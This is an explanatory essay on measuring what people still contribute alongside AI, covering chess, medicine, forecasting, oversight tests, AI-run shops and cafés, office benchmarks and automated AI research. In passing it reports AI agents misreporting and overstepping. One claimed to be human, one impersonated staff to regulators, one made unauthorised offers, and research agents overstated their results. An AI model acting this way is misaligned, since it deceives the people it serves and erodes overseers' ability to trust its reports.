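3. **Enough attempts to find rare failures.** Showing that AI fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 attempts without a failure. Showing that it fails less than 0.1% of the time takes about 3,000.
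4. **Full costs.** The comparison should include computing, checking, corrections and the harm from mistakes, including harm to people other than the employer.
5. **Blind judging and a long follow-up.** The judges should not know who did the work, and the test should last long enough for hidden mistakes to appear. An error in a tax return, for example, may not come to light until an audit years later.

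Even if AI passed, the result would apply only to the work accountants were doing at the time. Once AI took over their bookkeeping, they might spend more of their day on advice or negotiation, and a new test would have to cover that work too.

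## How can we measure what people still add?

Testing AI against accountants shows which does better alone, but accountants can also work with AI. Whether an office still needs accountants depends on how much worse its results would be without them, and counting who does each task doesn't measure that.

Counting the steps that involve people doesn't measure how much the work depends on them. Suppose one company's AI carries out 99 of the 100 steps in paying suppliers, and a manager does the other one, entering the code that the bank requires to release the money. Without that code, no supplier gets paid. At another company, a clerk clicks "approve" after each of the AI's 100 steps without reading anything, so the payments would be the same if the software skipped the approvals. A count of steps makes the first company look more automated, although only its payments would stop without people.

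### The removal test

The removal test measures how far output would fall if people stopped taking part and AI carried on alone. In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra applies the same test to farming. Tractors and harvesters do most of the heavy work, but if nobody could farm, the machines would stand idle and output would fall by 100%, just as it would have in the year 1000.

The loss can be written as

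loss from removing people = 1 − (output of AI alone) / (output of people and AI together)

Suppose people and AI at a translation agency together complete 100 pages an hour. The AI alone would complete 30 and the people alone 20. Removing the people would therefore cost 70% of output, and removing the AI would cost 80%. The agency has passed two of Cotra's three milestones:

- Adequacy is the first point at which AI alone produces anything. The agency has reached it, because its AI would still complete 30 pages.
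- Parity is the first point at which removing the AI would do more damage than removing the people. The agency has reached this too, because 80% is more than 70%.
- Supremacy is the first point at which removing the people would raise productivity. The agency is a long way from it, because its output would fall from 100 pages to 30.

The two losses add up to 150% because people and AI complement each other at the agency, so removing either one also makes the other less productive. The losses would add up to 100% only if people and AI together produced exactly the sum of what each produces alone. The total is even higher in farming. Cotra guesses that yields would fall by well over 90% without machines, and they would fall by 100% without people.

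The table keeps the output of each side alone at 30 and 20 pages, and changes only how well they work together.

| Pages an hour together | Loss from removing people | Loss from removing AI |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70% | 80% |
| 50 | 40% | 60% |
| 35 | 14% | 43% |
| 25 | −20% | 20% |

Parity holds in every row, because it depends only on whether AI alone produces more than people alone. The agency therefore could not tell from an announcement of parity whether dismissing its translators would be ruinous or profitable. In the last row, dismissing them would be profitable, because they slow the AI down and output would rise by 20% without them.

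Adequacy is hard to notice because an AI that had only just reached it might complete one page an hour, and no agency would hand over its work to test for that. Cotra would not be totally shocked to learn that AI research had already passed this threshold. Finding out would require a deliberate trial, such as giving AI a copy of the agency's work and keeping people away from it.

The result of such a trial would depend partly on how long people stay away. A power station might run normally without its staff for a weekend but fail within a year, whereas an office might do badly in the first week and recover as the AI reorganised the work. The result would also depend on whether the AI is allowed to reorganise. Cotra imagines replacing the missing people with large teams of AI agents, which is a fairer test than leaving their jobs unfilled. The trial must also remove everyone at once. If one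 of ten translators goes on holiday and the other nine cover the work, output does not fall, but it could still fall if all ten left.

### How people stopped helping at chess

Cotra's example of supremacy is chess. For about a decade after a computer beat the world champion in 1997, a person with a computer could still beat a computer alone. Between 2005 and 2008, eight "freestyle" tournaments were open to people, programs and teams of both. Two amateurs who were good with chess software won the first, ahead of grandmasters. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that human-computer teams consistently came first in these tournaments, although programs were already stronger than any person.

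In Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013), the economist Tyler Cowen described how people helped chess programs. They could tell a program which moves to analyze further and when to stop. They could also prepare traps in the opening for an opponent's program. Perhaps most usefully, they could run several programs, notice where the results differed and have the programs analyze those positions further.

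The teams' lead over computers is less clear in analysis of the games than in the tournament results. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Kenneth Regan used a newer program, Stockfish 4, to judge 850 freestyle performances and almost as many by computers alone from the same years. Freestyle teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choice of move, but their average error was slightly larger than the computers'. Neither result is conclusive, because Stockfish rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, far less than the players did, and the computers with the smallest errors played in matches with more thinking time than the freestyle events allowed.

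In chess, people stopped improving on a computer's play sooner in fast games than in slow ones. Cowen wrote in 2013 that people had for some time added nothing in games of a minute or less. In 90-minute games, the best human-computer teams had been ahead of computers alone around 2008, but by 2013 players on a computer chess forum suspected that this was no longer true. The same players thought that people still helped in correspondence chess, where a move can take a day. These were only enthusiasts' opinions, but later results are consistent with them. In 2017, a program playing alone won a freestyle tournament in which the best human-computer team came third.

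Correspondence players kept their advantage for longer. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), the world correspondence champion Jon Edwards describes a position where the programs of the time favoured a line that kept an extra pawn but led to an endgame neither side could win. Edwards looked further ahead, moved a rook instead and won. Programs based on neural networks have since made such finds very rare. Edwards won the world title with only two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from an opponent's clerical error, while a champion decades earlier had 12 more wins than losses. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) reports that about 98% of games in many correspondence tournaments now end in draws.

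When both chess players have a person and a program, draws suggest that there is little left for a person to add, but they do not prove that people add nothing, because neither side plays without a person. Cotra decides the question by cost, measuring success at chess in games won per dollar. A person who accepts every suggestion from a program can still draw against a program playing alone, but somebody has to pay for that person's time.

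Shoresh and Loewenstein studied what a weaker partner could still contribute. They paired Maia, a chess program trained to play like a strong amateur, with Leela, which had learned only by playing against itself. Whenever the two disagreed, a "manager" chose between their moves. The researchers scored a win as 1 and a draw as a half.

When Maia and Leela were about equally strong, they scored 0.40 and 0.35 alone against a common opponent. With a strong chess program as manager, the team scored up to 0.50. With a manager that had no chess knowledge but had learned from experience when to rely on each player, it scored 0.54. With an "oracle" that could simulate how the game would continue after each choice, it scored 0.80.

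The researchers then made Leela much stronger. Neither realistic manager could then make the team better than Leela alone, but the oracle still could. Maia still found some important moves that Leela missed, but identifying them took the oracle's foresight. People might similarly stop improving the result long before their knowledge stops being useful, because they no longer know when to overrule the machine.

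In Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), Cowen notes that chess programs again differ enough for the choice between them to matter, but that another program now makes that choice instead of a person.

### Experiments on people working with AI

Many studies of human-AI teams compare people who have AI with people who don't. For example, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) found that doctors included the right diagnosis among their suggestions in 62.3% of simulated consultations without AI and 74.6% with it. This shows that AI helped the doctors, but we would need a score for AI alone to tell whether the doctors improved on what it could do without them. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, calls an improvement on the unaided person "augmentation" and argues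 that this should not by itself count as "synergy", which requires the team to beat both the person and the AI working alone.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so nearly all used AI much weaker than today's.

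The result depended heavily on which partner was better. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations on average. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. They illustrate this with one research team's experiments, which used the same set-up for different tasks:

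| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Removing people would have cut accuracy on the birds by 17 percentage points, but raised it by 4 on the hotel reviews.

The way the experiments divided the work may have contributed to these losses. In more than 95% of the combinations, the person made the final decision after hearing from the AI. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the job. People and AI can more easily divide the work in tasks that involve creating something. Those tasks showed a small average gain, but it could have been due to chance.

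*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) argues that the experiments also gave people little chance to learn. Participants typically worked through about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback.

When people saw explanations of the AI's advice but got no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31 standard deviations. When people got both explanations and feedback, the combination did better by 0.30, though the uncertainty range includes no gain. None of the experiments randomly assigned which participants got feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the pattern. Still, someone who has worked with an AI for a year and seen its mistakes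 may well contribute more than the participants in these experiments did.

### Doctors with newer models

Trials with newer models have mostly found that AI helps doctors, but that AI alone does better than doctors using it. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, on written descriptions of difficult cases. Participants without AI included the right diagnosis among their top three 37.2% of the time, compared with 57.5% for those who saw GPT-5's suggestions and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

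Bad advice did little harm in this trial. Of 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after the doctor saw a wrong suggestion. The doctors lost far more by rejecting good advice. In 178 cases the doctor began with a wrong answer and GPT-5 offered a right one, but the doctor changed to a right answer in only 85.

*From Tool to Teammate* (2026) describes a trial with 70 clinicians that tried to make better use of both human and AI judgment. The clinician and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 75% with ordinary resources, 85% with the AI when it gave its opinion first, and 82% with the AI when they gave theirs first. The AI alone scored 90%, but the trial was too small to establish that it was better than clinicians working with it.

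*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes an earlier trial, from 2024, that found less benefit from AI than these two did. The 50 doctors in it scored 76% with a language model and 74% without it, a difference that could have been due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

A doctor's skill can still affect the result when AI gives advice. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026), 42 orthopaedic doctors diagnosed the same 40 cases before and after seeing suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Senior doctors improved from 58.7% to 83.3%, and less senior ones from 42.2% to 68.8%. If all the doctors had copied the AI, the two groups would have had the same final score.

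None of these results shows that a hospital would diagnose patients better without doctors. A written case already contains the symptoms, examination findings and test results, but in a hospital somebody has to obtain them from a patient who may be confused or frightened. The trials therefore remove people from only the last part of diagnosis. Bentegeac and colleagues also cite a review of thousands of studies of language models in medicine, which found that the models beat people in only 33% of direct comparisons. The models won less often when the tasks were more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. Many of those studies must have used older models, but the effect of realism is a good reason not to assume that scores on written cases would carry over to a ward.

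### Forecasters and the value of different mistakes

Forecasting avoids some of these problems, because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that was statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records, on the ForecastBench question set. People no longer had a clear advantage on these questions, but they might still have improved the AI's forecasts.

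In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) tested this in a small pilot with questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. The score was the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the actual outcome, multiplied by 100, so lower scores are better. Someone who always answered 50% would score 25.

| Forecasters | Number of people | Average error score |
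|---|---|---|
| People alone | 35 | 14.7 |
| AI alone (four models) | – | 5.5 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used AI to check their own guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with AI | 9 | 3.8 |

Ming's main conclusion is that a minority of people can improve on AI, and that curiosity, intellectual humility and the ability to see other points of view distinguish them. The evidence is thin. Ming sorted people into the three styles after watching how they worked, and only nine reasoned back and forth with the AI. Their lead over the average model could have been due to chance, and the two best models scored 4.6 alone. People who mostly adopted the AI's answers scored 10.4, worse than even the worst model's 7.1, which suggests that they changed those answers more than the label implies. Overall, people with AI averaged about 13.6, only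 slightly better than people without it and much worse than AI alone.

A person who forecasts worse than AI can still improve the AI's forecasts if the two make different mistakes. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that a weaker forecaster with unrelated errors can add more to a group than a stronger one who repeats what the group already knows.

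Suppose an AI predicting a party's share of the vote is typically wrong by 10 percentage points and a person by 20, and their errors are unrelated. The best weighted average gives the AI's forecast a weight of 80% and the person's 20%. Its typical error is

√(0.8² × 10² + 0.2² × 20²) ≈ 8.9 points

The person is half as accurate as the AI but reduces its error by 11%. A second AI that was equally accurate, but whose errors had a 0.9 correlation with the first AI's, would reduce the typical error only to 9.7 points.

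The benefit disappears if the person and the AI make similar mistakes. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the most accurate weighted average gives the person's forecast no weight. In general, the person's forecast gets a positive weight only if the correlation is lower than the AI's typical error divided by the person's. If the AI's typical error fell from 10 points to 5 and the person's stayed at 20, the correlation would have to be below 0.25. So as AI improves, people need information or ways of thinking that differ more from the AI's to keep helping.

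This calculation uses the best possible weights, but people often combine AI's advice with their own opinion badly. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who misuse advice, for example by treating information they share with the AI as independent evidence. In this model, the team beats both partners only when the AI is good enough to help the person but not good enough to replace them. This range narrows as the partners' information overlaps more. Above it, the best policy is to use the AI alone.

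Berger and colleagues note that synergy is well documented when a formula combines independent judgments from people and AI. An organisation might therefore benefit from people's opinions even if letting them make the final decision would worsen its results. A removal test would miss this contribution if it compared AI alone only with a setup in which people make the final decision.

### How much a person influences a decision

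It is often easier to find out whether a person changes decisions than whether the changes are improvements, because nobody needs to know the right answers. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure a person's causal responsibility as the share of uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the machine's output is known:

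responsibility = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the outcome and Y is the machine's output. H(Z) is the entropy of the outcome, a standard measure of uncertainty in bits, and H(Z | Y) is the entropy that remains for someone who knows Y. Responsibility is 0 if the machine's output fully determines the outcome, and 1 if knowing the output doesn't help predict the outcome at all.

Suppose an AI recommends auditing half of all tax returns, and an officer follows its recommendations except for a random 5%, which the officer reverses. Before anyone sees the recommendation, an audit is as uncertain as a coin toss, which is 1 bit. Afterwards there is a 95% chance that the officer will follow it, so the remaining uncertainty is

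−0.95 × log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 × log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits

The officer's responsibility is therefore about 0.29, despite changing only one decision in 20.

The measure shows influence, not benefit. If the AI is right 95% of the time, and its mistakes fall equally on returns it would audit and returns it would not, officers can get the same score with very different results:

| What the officer does | Responsibility | Correct decisions |
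|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 95% |
| Reverses 5% of decisions at random | 0.29 | 90.5% |
| Reverses exactly the AI's mistakes | 0.29 | 100% |
| Reverses every decision | 0 | 5% |

The officer who reverses everything scores zero because the AI's output still predicts the outcome perfectly. Few people would say this officer has no influence, so the measure works best in the usual case, where people mostly follow the machine.

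Douer and Meyer apply this measure to a weapon system that identifies targets and lets a human operator approve or stop each attack. They assume the operator is rational and knows how good the machine is. If the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's responsibility falls below 20%. If it is more than three times as good, responsibility is close to zero. The operator still has full authority in both cases, but has little reason to disagree with the machine.

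Operators keep more influence when they want something different from what the designers wanted, for example if they are much more reluctant to risk hitting a civilian. If the difference is large enough, the operator's responsibility rises to between 40% and 50%, even when the machine is three times as good at identifying targets. Whether that is an improvement depends on who judges the risks better, which this method doesn't measure.

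Douer and Meyer warn that organisations may keep people "in the loop" only to satisfy regulations, then blame them for outcomes they barely affected. In their later laboratory experiments, reported in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), people had little measured influence when they worked with much more capable systems, even in major roles, as the model predicted. The model's predictions also tracked how responsible people felt. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) extends the approach to single past events. It measures a person's unique contribution to the information behind a decision separately from how reasonable their action was, so an unhelpful intervention need not look like a good one.

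### Testing whether people are rubber-stamping

A person who approves nearly everything may be careless, or the AI may nearly always be right. To find out which, the AI researcher David Krueger suggests in *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* testing overseers with cases they ought to flag. Airport security software similarly adds images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags.

Suppose an insurer mixes 40 bad claims with 960 sound ones, all of which its AI has marked for payment. An overseer who rejects 5% of claims at random will catch about two bad ones and reject about 48 sound ones. An attentive overseer might catch 36 bad ones and reject ten sound ones. The test has to count rejected sound claims as well as rejected bad ones, because an overseer could catch every bad claim by rejecting all 1,000.

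The planted cases should resemble the mistakes the AI makes in practice, including subtle ones, and overseers should not know when to expect them. If 4% of test claims are bad but the AI normally makes one mistake in 10,000, overseers may be more alert during the test than in their ordinary work. Even a good result doesn't show that the insurer needs the overseer, because another AI might catch the same 36 claims. To find out, the insurer would have to give the same cases to an AI checker and see which bad claims only the overseer catches.

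A commenter on Krueger's post objects that such tests concentrate on failures that are expected and easy to define, and overlook why institutions fail even when individuals notice a problem. Managers may refuse to act because admitting a mistake could make them liable, or may act too slowly. If the overseer flags 36 of the 40 bad claims but the insurer stops only nine payments in time, oversight has failed even though the overseer passed the test. A better test would follow each planted case until the organisation acted on the warning or let the payment through, with a safeguard to stop any real money leaving.

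### When using more AI gives people more control

Krueger also objects that many proposed measures of gradual disempowerment do not distinguish uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. For example, Kulveit and colleagues' proposal to track AI's share of national output would count both the same way. Krueger argues that if everyone used AI to write all their code, they would not necessarily be disempowered in any important sense, since someone who could never program might finally get the software they want.

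People's ability to bring about what they intend is what matters in this view. Krueger contrasts an artist who can realise a particular vision with someone who prompts an AI and picks the best picture it produces. Their pictures may be equally good, but the person who picks has less control over what the picture will be. Similarly, a remote control for the universe would give its owner little power if its buttons had no labels.

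Krueger therefore suggests checking whether people can predict how a system will behave, and interviewing them about their use of it. Interviews can mislead, because people can feel in control of a system that is steering them. In a stronger test, people would write down what they want before using the AI, and someone else would judge how closely the result matches. By that standard, an architect who used AI for every drawing could have more control than one who drew by hand, even if the office could no longer produce a building plan without AI.

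## Can AI run a business or a research laboratory without staff?

Nobody has yet shown that AI can run a business or a research laboratory without staff. Since 2025, AI agents have managed a vending business, a shop and a café, but people carried the goods, made the coffee and stepped in when something went wrong. AI research is probably closer to running without people, and the evidence is best there.

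### What an organisation has to do for itself

An organisation has to choose its own work, find the information it needs and decide who may act. It also has to notice its own mistakes, coordinate people's work, deal with customers and officials, and keep going for years.

Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *Harder Than the Task*, call this "organisational difficulty", as opposed to the technical difficulty of the task itself. In their example, a company has merged with another, and a personnel officer has to work out the date from which each employee's service counts. The calculation is trivial, but the answer may depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant and some former employees, and these sources may conflict or be confidential.

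Barres and Barton found that only 118 of 522 prominent AI tests (23%) claimed to include any organisational difficulty, such as scattered information, divided authority or conflicting interests. Almost none tested work with colleagues. Both work at Mercor, which supplies data to AI developers and may gain from demand for new tests, but their count is consistent with the narrow coverage that Wang and colleagues found.

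### A shop in an office

The start-up Andon Labs has run the longest series of trials with real businesses. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the first, a small shop in the lunchroom of Anthropic's San Francisco office. An agent called Claudius, based on Claude, chose the stock, found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers. Claudius lost money in the first phase, which lasted about a month. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

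For the second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models and gave Claudius better tools. It could now see what it had paid for each item, browse suppliers' websites and take payment before it placed an order. Anthropic also made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them, which was one of the most useful changes. The business expanded to New York and London, and weekly losses became rare.

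Anthropic had less success when it added a manager, an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash that was supposed to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash tripled the number of refunds, doubled store credits and approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Cash and Claudius used the same underlying model and missed many of the same problems. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

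People did more of the work than one would guess from the business's profits. Claudius had no way to pay suppliers, so a person had to approve every purchase. People also delivered the goods, filled the fridges and stepped in when the agents ran into trouble. Claudius once tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, and another time announced that an employee had been elected the real chief executive.

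Most of the shop's customers were colleagues having fun, so it was unusually easy to cheat and to rescue. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that *Wall Street Journal* reporters who tested the system in their newsroom manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock.

### A shop and a café on the street

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco called Andon Market and put an agent called Luna in charge. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but it also made scheduling mistakes and placed large orders the shop did not need. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reports that the shop had empty windows, no price tags and many candles.

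Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. In September, Slashdot linked to an account by a visitor who found no customers in the shop, which was losing money fast.

*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August Luna dismissed a worker who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written the attendance policy but lost track of it, and needed a reminder to look it up. The dismissal may have been fair, but Luna relied on someone else to remember that the policy existed.

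Mona, an agent that uses Google's Gemini, manages the café in Stockholm. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet access, advertised for staff, secured a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. It was much worse at routine ordering. Mona bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and on some days it ordered bread so late that the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected that the cause was the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can process at once. When an old order drops out of the window, the agent can no longer take it into account.

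Staff caught some of these mistakes. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven. The baristas pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports a more serious failure, in which Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators.

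The café took about $4,700 in its first two weeks, or about $330 a day. By the middle of May it had sold $5,700 worth of food and drink and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, some of it on setting up. In November it was still not making a profit. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that it made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days running the model cost as much as the café took in, or more. Ten sales would have to average $33 each to match the daily takings of the first two weeks, so trade has almost certainly fallen a long way since then.

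The losses are weak evidence about AI's ability to manage a business. Many new cafés with human managers lose money too, and no trial gave a person the same budget and premises for comparison. Publicity also brought in early customers who came to see the AI and had little reason to return.

The trials are better evidence about which jobs AI did not take over. Baristas made and served everything at the café, and Andon Labs signed the café's lease. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Andon Labs is the legal employer of the workers at the San Francisco shop. Luna told Sherwood News that a board of advisers at Andon Labs helps with certain things. The people at Andon Labs do little of the day-to-day management, but a landlord, a dismissed worker or a city inspector would have nobody else to hold responsible.

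Robots may eventually do the physical work. In November 2026 the Chinese company Agibot had six humanoid robots take over duties at an open convenience store in Shanghai for 24 hours. Two of them performed too poorly to stay in their roles, according to TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026). The manufacturer's one-day broadcast also cannot show how the robots would hold up over months of use, and Pei's figures suggest that wear could be a serious problem for their hands.

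### Simulated offices

A simulated office is cheaper than a café, and researchers can rerun the same day to see whether an agent succeeds every time. An early example was TheAgentCompany, released by Xu and colleagues in December 2024. It put agents in a simulated software company where language models played coworkers, who mostly just supplied information the agent needed. The best agent at launch completed 24% of the 175 tasks.

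Tests from 2026 add other parts of office work. Microsoft's *CORPGEN advances AI agents for real work* describes a test with up to 46 tasks in one six-hour session. Ordinary agents completed 16.7% of their tasks under a light load but 8.7% under the full load. *AutoBuddy* (2026) gives an agent one employee's mail, chat, calendar and files, and the agent must work out what needs doing. ORGWorld, an anonymous conference submission, also tests agents as colleagues within a company, though its developers scripted the other employees' lines.

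*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gives the simulated colleagues more freedom. An agent spends a working day in one of 60 occupations. It starts with a position, an email address and a folder of new-employee material, but is not told what its task is. The 100 workdays involve 482 colleagues, played by a language model, who have their own goals and authority. They may refuse a request or press for something they should not get. The agent passes a day only if it meets every requirement.

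The best agent, GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest setting, passed 68.2% of days on a single attempt. With three attempts at each day, it passed 84.0% of days at least once but only 50.0% all three times. An employer would care most about the last figure, because an agent at work cannot take back the emails it sent during a failed attempt.

One of the days shows how a capable agent fails. Astra was the programming director of a television station whose local show had to make way for a network broadcast. It rebuilt the schedule and told everyone who needed to know. But in two of three attempts, it also offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had agreed. In one of those two, it tried to withdraw the offer later that afternoon, but the advertiser had already seen it.

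Most failures were of this organisational kind. The table shows how often the average agent met each type of requirement, and its lead over professionals who took the same role on 27 of the days.

| Type of requirement | Average agent | Lead over professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | 92.8% | 26 points |
| Organisational, apart from discretion | 76.3% | 21 points |
| Keeping confidences and treating colleagues fairly | 61.3% | 1 point, which could be chance |

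The professionals were at a disadvantage because they did not know the company and their clock ran eight times faster than real time. Those without an AI assistant passed only 6.2% of their days. People who had worked at the company for years would surely have done better, so the results do not show that agents make better colleagues than people. A score of 50% does not show that agents are worse either, especially since the researchers kept only days that at least one of four AI models had failed.

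When models reasoned for longer, their failures to take required actions fell by 30%, but their forbidden actions fell by only 10%. Models with higher general ability did better on nearly everything, but general ability did not reliably predict which models could keep a secret, though that finding is based on only 36 requirements.

Barres and colleagues also ran a side experiment that matters more than the scores for a firm without people. They asked five models to read records of whole workdays, without the list of requirements, and judge whether the agent had handled the day well. Four of the five objected to only 22% to 38% of the failed days. The models approved the television director's two bad days on all 30 readings, and in many of those readings they described the unauthorised offer and called it correct. If these models had staffed the office, none would have objected to those two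 days' work, just as Seymour Cash did not object to the onions.

Given the list, a fairly cheap model agreed with the reviewers' final judgment on 97.8% of requirements. AI can therefore check for such mistakes if someone has specified who may promise what. In this test, researchers decided what each day required and other people reviewed their decisions. A firm without staff would need AI that could work out the rules itself and notice when they no longer suited the business.

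### Projects that last longer than a day

Longer projects raise a different problem, because an agent has to build on its own earlier work. For *DeliverBench*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked with 13 experts to reconstruct 11 real projects, including a company refinancing, an audit and a set of legal contracts. Each project has several stages, with new documents and client feedback along the way. If a client corrects a payment, the agent has to record the correction in a note and also change the payment schedule and every calculation that uses it.

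Claude Opus 5 scored highest, with 65.0 out of 100 for the finished projects. It passed half of the 150 individual stages, for which the pass mark was 90. All seven systems tested scored 11 to 19 points lower on the final package than on the individual stages. In one package, a closing memo and a list of tasks gave different accounts of what was holding up the project.

Each document might look fine to the person who asked for it, but a client needs the documents to be consistent with one another. The same weakness left Mona with too many gloves. It may be among the easier ones to fix, since Claudius improved considerably once it had proper records of its stock. Models newer than Opus 5 might also do better.

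### Could an AI laboratory run itself?

The work of an AI laboratory suits AI unusually well because most of it happens on computers and researchers can measure much of the result by testing the models they produce. In May 2026, Jack Clark estimated in *Automating AI Research* that there was an over 60% chance that an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, but he uses public evidence in his argument.

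Part of that evidence is rapid improvement on individual research skills. On a test of reproducing published results from the original code, the top score rose from 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. Another test asked models to speed up a small training program. A person is expected to need four to eight hours to make it four times faster, and by April 2026 an Anthropic model could make it 52 times faster. AI was weaker at the broader job of turning raw language models into useful ones. The top systems scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for versions that human researchers made.

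Clark also argues that AI advances mostly when somebody makes a system bigger, finds out what breaks and repairs it, so a laboratory could keep making progress without brilliant ideas. If that is right, engineering skill is most of what AI needs to run a laboratory. But a laboratory also has to choose which experiments deserve its computing power, and none of these tests measures how well AI does that.

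Clark also describes a danger in letting AI build AI without human intervention. Suppose a method of keeping AI to its intended aims works 99.9% as well in each generation as in the one before. It would work about 95% as well as at the start after 50 generations, and about 60% as well after 500.

### How much of Anthropic's research does Claude lead?

Anthropic has published the most direct estimate of how much of a research laboratory's work AI leads. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

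The main weakness of these ratings is that models made them. A project's records include everything the agent wrote, but may leave out the conversation in which a researcher chose the direction, so the ratings could give Claude too much credit. Models may also be bad at judging work like their own, as they were with the television schedule. Researchers could check for this by rating a random sample of projects themselves, without seeing the models' ratings.

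The estimate also depends on how much extra work AI creates. Imagine a laboratory where people lead 100 projects a month. Claude then starts leading 35 more, on ideas nobody previously had time to try. Claude would lead 26% of the projects (35 of 135), although people would lead as many as before. If the extra projects were the least promising, they would account for much less than 26% of the laboratory's progress.

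METR looked at results instead in its November 2026 report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. With access to internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It concluded that most of the speedup probably came from AI's help with the research. In a separate review, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, so the company's own accounts do not always overstate it.

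Outsiders cannot fully check METR's reasoning either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the evidence could help other developers speed up.

Even a precise figure would cover only half of the removal test. If AI's help explained the whole doubling, removing the AI would cut the pace of progress by about 50%. But the doubling doesn't show how much progress would continue without the people, since the AI might keep going at half speed or stop.

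### What happens when agents do the research alone

Two studies come closer to an answer by having AI do the research. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-devised method they had not seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models wrote reports that overstated their results.

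If we treat this as a small removal test, the loss from removing people was 85% with one model and 98% with the other. The comparison is harsh because Epoch chose a method that had worked. Human researchers also try many ideas that lead nowhere, and a typical team with the same budget might not have matched that method. Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the problem. They already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it.

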